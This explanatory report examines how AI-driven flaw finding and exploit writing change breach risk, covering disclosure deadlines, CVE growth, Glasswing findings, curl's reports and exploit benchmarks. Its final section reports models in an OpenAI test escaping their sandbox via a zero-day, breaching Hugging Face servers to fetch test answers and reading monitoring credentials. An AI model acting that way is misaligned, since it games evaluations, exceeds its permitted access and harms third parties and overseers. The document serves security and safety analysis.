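# How AI-driven discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities affects breach risk

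## How does a software flaw lead to a breach?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner did not permit. Criminals, spies and others use vulnerabilities to get into other people's computers, and a breach occurs when they reach data or systems they have no right to access. Finding vulnerabilities and writing attacks that use them used to take skilled people weeks. AI systems now do both, often faster and for less money. Breaches will not necessarily increase to match, because a lot has to happen after a flaw is discovered before anyone loses data.

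In this invented example, a small software company called Harrow makes one product, Depot, a server program that organisations use to exchange large files with outsiders. In March 2023 a Harrow programmer adds an upload page but leaves out a check, which lets strangers without an account run their own commands on a Depot server. Nobody notices the flaw, and about 4,000 organisations install the new version, including a chain of dental clinics that uses it to send X-rays to specialists.

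### Who might find the flaw

The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, from the start, though it harms nobody for three years. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" when someone exploits it. This means that someone reads data they should not see, alters it, or stops the system from working. An exploit is the code or input someone uses to gain something from a system through its vulnerability, and none exists for Depot until somebody writes it.

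Harrow's own engineers, an outside researcher or someone with malicious intent might find the flaw. Public records mainly cover people who report what they find. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, traced the credits on some 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Individual researchers found 52.6% of them, other organisations such as security firms and universities found 16.5%, and the vendors' own staff found 4.0%. The finder of the remaining 27.0% is unknown. The vendors' true share is probably higher, because Mosk counted a flaw as found internally only when there was explicit evidence. Many outside researchers work for bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports of flaws in their products. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

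Attackers keep the flaws they find secret, so investigators learn of them only when an attack comes to light. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was publicly available. Spyware companies and their customers accounted for more of the attributed cases than state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking them. Espionage groups linked to China accounted for at least ten of the flaws, and financially motivated criminals for nine.

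### Disclosure and the 90-day clock

In February 2026 an outside researcher finds the missing check and reports it privately to Harrow. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the vendor time to prepare a patch (a corrected version of the faulty code) before making the details public. Mosk notes that researchers often allow 90 days. They may report to the vendor directly, through a bounty programme or through a coordinating body. If the vendor never answers, researchers can publish without its cooperation.

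The deadline is meant to make vendors fix flaws faster. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set one because it was concerned that patches took too long to reach users. By the team's own count (Project Zero, 2019), vendors had fixed 1,629 of the flaws it reported within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published 60 with no patch available.

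Ninety days of secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the same flaw in the meantime. That used to be a fair bet. In November 2026 two organisations that report many flaws decided that it no longer was, and both gave rediscovery, the independent finding of one flaw by a second party, as a reason:

- Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists, and has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install one. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, as Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced.
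- The AI developer Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, from 1 January 2027. Its limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. The terms are in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening disclosure deadlines would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying if they saw no hope of meeting the deadline. That is why the schedule is gradual. Anthropic will still negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline reduces the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before it is disclosed, but increases the chance that the details come out before the patch does. The right balance changes as vendors get faster.

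China regulates the disclosure of software flaws rather than leaving it to custom. Its rules, in force since September 2021 and summarised by Mosk, require vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days and forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available.

### Identifiers, scores and lists of exploited flaws

Harrow finishes its patch on day 41 and publishes it with a security notice. On the same day, the flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international list that gives each flaw an identifier so that people know they are discussing the same one. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these identifiers. Many of these organisations are software vendors, which number the flaws in their own products.

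The Depot flaw also gets a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical. The score measures how severe a flaw is, though people often read it as a probability of attack. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NIST's scores cover a flaw's fixed characteristics and leave out whether anyone is attacking it and how much a given organisation depends on the software. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, NIST staff assume the worst and enter 10.0. Silvanovich makes a related point about disclosure, which is that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it.

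Vulnerability scoring has not kept up with the number of reported flaws. NIST (2026) reported that submissions to the CVE list grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher again in early 2026. In April, NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry and now puts the most important ones first.

After publication, Harrow's customers know they need the update, and attackers can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. A criminal group does this and has a working exploit within a week. The Depot flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix that many users have not installed. The dental clinics have not installed it because their one technician is waiting for a quiet weekend. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patching delay.

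If the criminals had found the flaw before the researcher did, they could have used it as a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. The clinics could then have been breached even if they had done everything right. Something similar happened in 2025 to companies running Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for managing a business. Charrier and colleagues date the first attacks to 9 August at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a patch. By late September the attackers, who claimed a link to the extortion brand CL0P, were writing to executives at many organisations to say they had the organisations' data.

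A security firm notices the group trying its exploit on Depot servers, and the flaw goes onto a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known catalogue, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each flaw in the agency's catalogue to have a CVE identifier, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration exploit does not count. A failed attempt does count, even against a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers, so a listing shows that someone attacked but not that anyone got in.

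Attackers are known to have exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities in Mosk's data within two or three months of publication, and VulnCheck (2026) reports the same figure for 2025. The true share must be somewhat higher because some attacks go unseen, but even if it were several times as high, the great majority of published flaws would remain unexploited.

### From entry to breach

On a Friday evening the group takes control of the clinics' Depot server, which holds some recent X-rays. The patient records and billing details are on another machine. To reach them, the intruders have to learn the layout of the network, obtain an administrator's password and get into the records system. They then have to copy the data out before anyone reacts. Defenders have a chance to stop them at every stage. Separating the file server from the rest of the network might have blocked them, or an alert might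 have woken someone in time to respond.

Getting from a software flaw to a breach can take many steps. Mosk reports that in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, a simulated attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. On well-protected devices such as phones, a single flaw may not even be enough to give the attacker initial access. Charrier and colleagues describe several attacks in 2025 that combined three or more vulnerabilities to achieve one objective.

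No alarm goes off at the clinics. Two weeks later the group has the records of 90,000 patients and sends a ransom demand, and the clinics have suffered a breach. The telecoms company Verizon, whose annual report on breaches is the most widely cited, defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach, in the wording that ASIS International quotes, requires "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to someone unauthorised. The Friday break-in alone might have remained an incident. The losses come afterwards, from the investigation, legal costs, closed clinics and perhaps a ransom.

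The group could have done all of this without the Depot flaw, by telephoning a receptionist while posing as technical support or by trying passwords stolen from another company. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, so most started some other way.

### Why a speed-up can stop partway

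The route from flaw to loss has five links: people or machines find flaws, someone writes exploits, attackers launch attacks, some of the intrusions succeed, and the victims lose something. A rough sum shows how they combine. Suppose that 40,000 flaws become public in a year, that attackers exploit 1% of them, that they try each of those 400 flaws on 500 organisations, and that 2% of the attempts end in a breach. (All these numbers except the 1% are invented.) The result is

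40,000 × 0.01 × 500 × 0.02 = 4,000 breaches.

If AI doubles the number of flaws found and attackers still exploit 1% of them, breaches also double. But if attackers would only work on 400 flaws anyway, because they lack the staff for more or because 400 already give them as many victims as they can handle, the exploited share falls to 0.5% and breaches stay at 4,000. Breaches may even fall if vendors fix the extra flaws before any attacker finds them.

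There is some evidence that disclosing more flaws does not always lead to more being exploited. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so that they could search their own and open-source software. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms without access. Compared with other large non-Chinese firms, the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the exploited share fell. The study covers only a few months, and the defenders had the better tool, so it provides little evidence about what happens when attackers are the ones who find more flaws.

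Other steps between a flaw and a breach also have limits. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through that programme on 1 October 2026. As searching became easier, automated submissions had surged beyond what people could check, and the vast majority were invalid. VulnCheck counted published exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, but much of the growth in published exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. In 2025 the firm added 884 flaws to its list of those known to have been exploited, and about 420 of them had 2025 identifiers. Exploit code, working or not, was therefore available for about 25 times as many of that year's flaws as attackers were known to have used.

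AI could also ease several of these limits at once. If it raised three of the factors in the calculation by 50% each, breaches would more than triple, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. It is therefore hard to estimate the change in total breaches from a measurement at one link without knowing something about the others.

Much public argument about AI and hacking confuses three rates. The rate of discovery is the number of new flaws that people find in a given period, usually measured by CVE counts. These counts omit flaws that the finders keep secret, and they rise when more people search, even if the software is no worse than before. The rate of exploitation is the number of flaws that attackers use. The measured rate depends on what defenders detect, and a flaw used once counts the same as one used on thousands of victims. The rate of breaches is the number of victims, however the intruder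 got in. Good figures for it are scarce. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but these are only the ones its analysts examined, and the number can grow simply because more organisations share their data. If the criminals got into 60 of Depot's 4,000 customers and took data from all 60, Harrow's missing check would count as one discovered flaw, one exploited flaw and 60 breaches.

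## How much faster does AI find software flaws?

Several companies that searched their own code with one of the newest AI models found flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Growth of the public CVE list has sped up less. By autumn 2026 the list was growing about three times as fast as a year earlier, and AI probably explains most of that increase. Flaws usually reach the list only after people have checked and reported them, and often fixed them, and that work has not kept up with the search.

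### From random testing to reading code

Developers have searched for flaws with automated tools for decades. The usual method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and checks whether it crashes. Fuzzing costs little to run and can continue day and night. But it does not take into account what the code is for, so it tends to miss flaws that appear only when several unlikely things happen in a particular order.

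In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in the database engine SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. DARPA, a US military research agency, held a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 that nobody had planted. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

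A current system works much like a patient human reviewer. The model reads part of a program, guesses where it might fail, writes an input that should make it fail, and runs it. If nothing happens, it tries another guess. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out flaws, but too many answers were wrong for this to be practical. Once models could run their own tests, they could discard most bad guesses before a person saw them, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that each step in hacking either works or fails at once, and that models improve fastest where feedback is that quick.

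Memory errors are the easiest flaws to test for. For example, a program might reserve space for a 32-character file name but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes take over the program. An ordinary test input will often crash it, and standard tools detect many of the errors that cause no crash, so the model can clearly tell, with very little effort, whether it has found one. About seven in ten of the CVE records that Anthropic (2026) lists from its scans of open-source software are memory errors. That share partly reflects what Anthropic chose to scan, since many of the projects use C or C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer.

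The missing check in Harrow's upload page would be harder to confirm, because Depot runs as coded and does not crash when a stranger uploads a file and runs a command. To recognise the flaw, a reviewer has to know that Harrow meant the page only for account holders, which Harrow may never have written down. Most flaws of logic or permission pose the same problem, because testing a program doesn't reveal what its owner intended.

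Models do find some of these flaws. Anthropic's list includes a way to gain administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in, and a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Such flaws may also matter out of proportion to their number, because attackers are known to have used only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic, and neither is a memory error. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes one as an injection flaw, which lets outsiders insert their own commands into a database query, and the other as a way to forge a login session.

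### Firefox's 423 fixes in a month

Firefox offers the clearest before-and-after comparison, because Mozilla counts its security fixes every month and has said how it found the flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

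Mozilla then built its own search system and later ran Claude Mythos Preview in it. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. This is the roughly sixfold jump that Aldasoro and colleagues report, and April's total was about 17 times the 2025 monthly average.

AI found most of them. Mozilla attributes 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 and 41 to outside reports. It says the other 111 are split roughly equally between flaws Mythos found that were fixed in other releases, flaws found by other models, and flaws found by older techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's own AI system therefore found about 345 of the flaws, or four in five, and some of the outside reporters may have used AI as well.

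April's total probably overstates the lasting change, though. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another 20, so Mozilla was partly clearing a backlog. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last or fall as the old bugs run out. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which few software projects could match.

Not all of the 423 flaws Mozilla fixed would have let an attacker into someone's computer. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws Mythos found as high severity, but it bases that rating on the type of crash and does not usually check whether an attack would work. Firefox also runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker generally needs to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla saw in its logs that the models had repeatedly tried one known escape route and failed because an earlier redesign had closed it.

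Almost none of this appears in the public count of flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE identifiers.

### Project Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partner organisations. The partners searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic ran the model on open-source projects. News reports often mix up the results of these two searches, which differ greatly in size and in how far outsiders can check them.

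Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical severity, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. By October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. It added 5,500 from open-source scanning and said more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, The Hacker News reported.

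For comparison, the whole world published 93,450 CVEs between January and early November 2026. That figure and the partners' 129,000 can both be right, because many of the partners' flaws will never get their own CVE entry. Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, where customers have no update to install. Without CVE entries, outsiders have no way to check most of the 129,000.

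The open-source search is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a dashboard. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard had 23,019 findings in May, and that VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVEs to them by the end of July. The dashboard showed the following figures on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 | 100% |
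| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Known to be patched | 629 | 1.7% |
| Given a CVE identifier | 230 | 0.6% |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without outside review, so the stages do not nest exactly.)

The biggest drop comes at the first step, mainly because outside reviewers have not yet looked at five out of six candidates. Six firms do the checking for Anthropic, and for each finding they have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report that a maintainer can use. False alarms account for little of the drop, since the firms confirm 94% of the candidates they review.

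That 94% includes real bugs that someone else had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix because no attacker could reach them. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the reviewed sample may not resemble the rest.

After review, maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, still have to fix the flaws. In May Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers decide whether to publish a CVE entry, so some fixes don't have one. The dashboard also counts 503 advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and some of those flaws have a CVE identifier too.

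Other findings were already known. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, up from two in September. They made up more than a fifth of its 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 findings. VulnCheck argues that the longer findings sit in a queue, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the same flaw. That is plausible, and the same worry led Anthropic and Project Zero to shorten their disclosure deadlines. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so some of the increase may come from duplicates that were recorded late.

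The models also overrate the severity of the flaws they find. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings with ratings available from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

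VulnCheck considers the results underwhelming. By 9 November it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, up from 126 in July but only about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. Its count is higher than Anthropic's 230 partly because it also searches other records for credits to Anthropic. It calls the project's record on fixes "a staggering failure", since the ledger showed only 15 more fixes in November than in September. The dashboard shows more progress over the same period, with patches rising from 421 to 629. But Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in those two months, far more than maintainers patched, so the backlog still grew.

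The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust data it will not release. The evidence on whether Mythos is better is mixed. It found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, but Mozilla was improving its search system at the same time. In curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, Mythos had found one confirmed vulnerability by May. Engineers at the security company Aisle have found 35 in curl with their own AI tools, more than any other group or person, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). If Schneier is right, restricting access to Mythos does less to limit discovery than Anthropic's announcements implied.

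### False reports, and then too many true ones

Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years, has published an unusually full record of how AI changed the reports a small project receives. At first, AI only made them worse. In July 2025, curl was getting about two security reports a week. Stenberg (2025), *Death by a thousand slops*, reports that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", confident accounts of flaws that did not exist, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the false reports included invented functions and made-up crash logs. A person could produce one in minutes, but a volunteer then had to spend hours showing that it was false.

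Stenberg stopped paying for valid curl reports on 1 February 2026 (Stenberg 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*), unsure whether that would be enough to stop the junk. The number of reports then doubled, but they were now good. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to around 15%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026).

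Real discoveries rose about tenfold, by a rough calculation. Two reports a week, with 5% genuine, amount to one real vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week, with 15% genuine, amount to about one every week. The mid-2025 rate was unusually low, so the long-run increase is smaller, but curl's June release still fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in its history.

In October Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring. Hundreds of reports had arrived in the previous few months, and every one involved AI to some extent. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) told people who urged him to throw away AI reports, "We really cannot ignore vulnerability reports". Most reports now come with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be the hardest part of a reporter's job. They are also far too long, and the models remain bad at telling a vulnerability from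 an ordinary bug, though he says human reporters are too.

That distinction mattered when Anthropic's own scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirm, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards.

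That 11% is not a reliable estimate for all of Anthropic's candidates. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Stenberg said curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

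Accurate reports have proved a heavier burden than false ones because each needs a proper assessment. In one week of October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter of 24 October 2026. On 26 October, curl therefore began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a "survival strategy" for maintainers close to their limit. The policy gives up secrecy for less serious flaws, and it depends on the team's quick first guess at severity being right.

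Google, which froze its open-source bounty that same month, was still receiving mostly invalid reports. Rewards may be part of the reason, since they make it worthwhile to submit many guesses in case one is right. Curl's reports improved soon after it stopped paying, but the models were also improving quickly in those months, so it is unclear whether ending the rewards helped.

### How much of the rise in CVEs is due to AI?

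Aldasoro and colleagues found that an average of about seven critical CVEs were published each day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only the seven weeks to 18 May. It also comes from NIST's database, and in April 2026 NIST changed which entries it prioritizes, so the periods may not be fully comparable.

The total number of CVEs published also rose. Garrity found 45% more in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, and the pace seems to have picked up sharply since. He counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published. That implies about 35,000 CVEs, or 195 a day, up from roughly 130 a day in the second half of 2025. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 for the year by 9 November, which leaves about 58,000 for the 132 days from the start of July, or about 440 a day. In February 2026 FIRST,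 an international association of security response teams, had forecast about 59,000 CVEs for the entire year.

Very few of these entries credit AI. Garrity combined two lists and found 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Even if all of them dated from the first half of 2026, they would make up only 3% of that period's CVEs and about a tenth of the increase over the previous half-year.

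The true share must be higher, because credits usually name a person or company, not the tools they used. Every recent report to curl involved AI, and Stenberg's spring poll suggested the same for dozens of other large open-source projects. Mozilla's three entries for 316 bugs also distort the count by hiding bugs that AI found.

Some of the growth has causes other than better searching. More organisations now issue CVE identifiers, including firms that specialise in plugins for WordPress, the website software. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to three such firms, which began assigning identifiers to plugin flaws on a large scale. VulnCheck has also been issuing more identifiers. Aldasoro and colleagues add that there is now more software, and more people study it for a living. They also suggest that the step up around 2022 may be connected with the arrival of AI coding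 assistants. If programmers write more code with AI's help, there is more code that could contain mistakes, and AI would be raising the count by adding flaws as well as by finding them.

These other causes mostly build up over years. They could explain the rise from seven critical flaws a day to ten, but they don't easily explain a total that more than tripled in about a year, unless a few organisations published large backlogs at once. AI-assisted searching is the most likely main cause of the 2026 jump, mostly by researchers whose CVE entries don't mention it, but CVE credits are too incomplete to estimate what percentage of the jump it caused.

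## How well can AI turn a flaw into a working attack, and who has access to that ability?

An attacker can do little with a flaw until someone writes an exploit for it, and one exploit usually gives access to only one machine. In 2026, AI models quickly got better at both writing exploits and carrying out whole intrusions. That spring, the strongest model in public tests wrote working exploits for about one flaw in six, with standard defences turned off, and took over a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. Only organisations selected by Anthropic could use it. By mid-2026, models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leaders. If that gap held, anyone could download a model with the same ability by about November.

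### From a crash to a working exploit

An attacker can crash the program from the earlier example, which reserves space for a 32-character file name and never checks the length, by giving it one long name. Taking over the program is much harder, because the attacker has to control exactly what lands in the overwritten memory. Modern systems deliberately make that difficult, for example by putting code and data at different addresses each time a program runs.

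*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models could turn a flaw that crashes a program into an attack that takes control of it. The test used 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the problem. It then had one attempt of up to two hours to run its own code on the target and read a secret stored there. An attack counted only if it used the given flaw.

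Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 (13%). The older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15.

The standard defences were off in those runs. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and reran the tasks each model had completed, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. These defences, which most computers already have, stopped about seven in ten of the best model's attacks. The remaining 45 matter more for breach risk, since attackers mostly face targets with these defences on.

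In other ways the 17% is too low. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. Mythos Preview also obtained the secret another 69 times through a different flaw from the one it was given, which a real attacker would count as a success. Two hours was also too short to show the model's limit. With six hours per flaw, it kept adding successes, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 within the first half hour and then stopped improving.

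(A Claude model alone judged whether Mythos Preview had used the right flaw. On 58 cases that human experts also judged, Claude made two mistakes, both in favour of the model under test, so the 157 may be slightly high.)

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known V8 flaws with all of V8's defences on. For each of these flaws, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit. The benchmark graded progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The models could also see the fix, as an attacker working on an n-day would. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 reached the final step, on one flaw and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. An attacker who reached the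 final step still wouldn't control someone's computer, because Chrome, like Firefox, runs web pages inside an outer sandbox.

People often quote ExploitBench as a single score. Mosk gives 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, mostly from tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The score is the percentage of attack goals a model achieves, with credit for partial progress, so reading 40.7 as the share of flaws GPT-5.5 can fully exploit would badly overestimate its ability. GPT-5.5's score is 71% of Mythos Preview's, but in Lee and Brumley's runs it produced one complete exploit while Mythos Preview produced 18.

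Newer models have surpassed these results. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored about 70 on ExploitBench, according to comparison scores in the *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% in two hours and 35% in six. Developers may have run these tests under slightly different conditions from the original studies, but scores are clearly rising, and December's best models are probably better still.

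On the same list, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 93% on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 known flaws in web applications. Lee and Brumley note that the best AI agents scored at most 13% in the original study of that test. Attacks on web applications are easier because they mostly don't have to get past memory protections. Harrow's missing check is one of these easier flaws, and once someone knows that Depot's upload page lets strangers in, there is little left to write. The scores for V8 and the Linux kernel therefore measure performance on hard exploits, and many flaws that criminals use are easier to exploit.

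### Taking over a simulated network

After breaking in, the group that attacked the dental clinics still had to learn the network's layout, find a password and reach the patient records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this kind of work alone.

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into one system and retrieve a hidden secret. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues give Mythos Preview 68.6%, apparently from a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The 68.6% figure is better for comparing the two models, which performed about equally.

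These short challenges are becoming too easy to be informative. AISI rates each one by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt.

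AISI tests models' ability to carry out whole intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

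AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete that range. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

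The ranges' most important limitation is that they have no security staff or software watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The model also starts with access to the network, and the builders made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could beat a well-defended one. It plans to add monitoring and live responses to future ranges.

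That conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound, because many organisations are small and weakly defended. No alarm went off at the dental clinics during the two weeks the intruders spent there. But the range results provide little evidence about attacks on a bank with people watching its network around the clock.

Some recent models are far behind the leaders. In tests included in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the security firm Irregular found that the Beam model was a capable assistant for familiar kinds of attack but could not complete a difficult intrusion by itself.

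### When models entered real systems during tests

Several models have faced real organisations instead of simulated ones, though no one intended this. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model on ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards off. Fortune (2026) reported that the models correctly guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held the answers to the test. They used a zero-day to break out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and went to get the answers.

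They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security.

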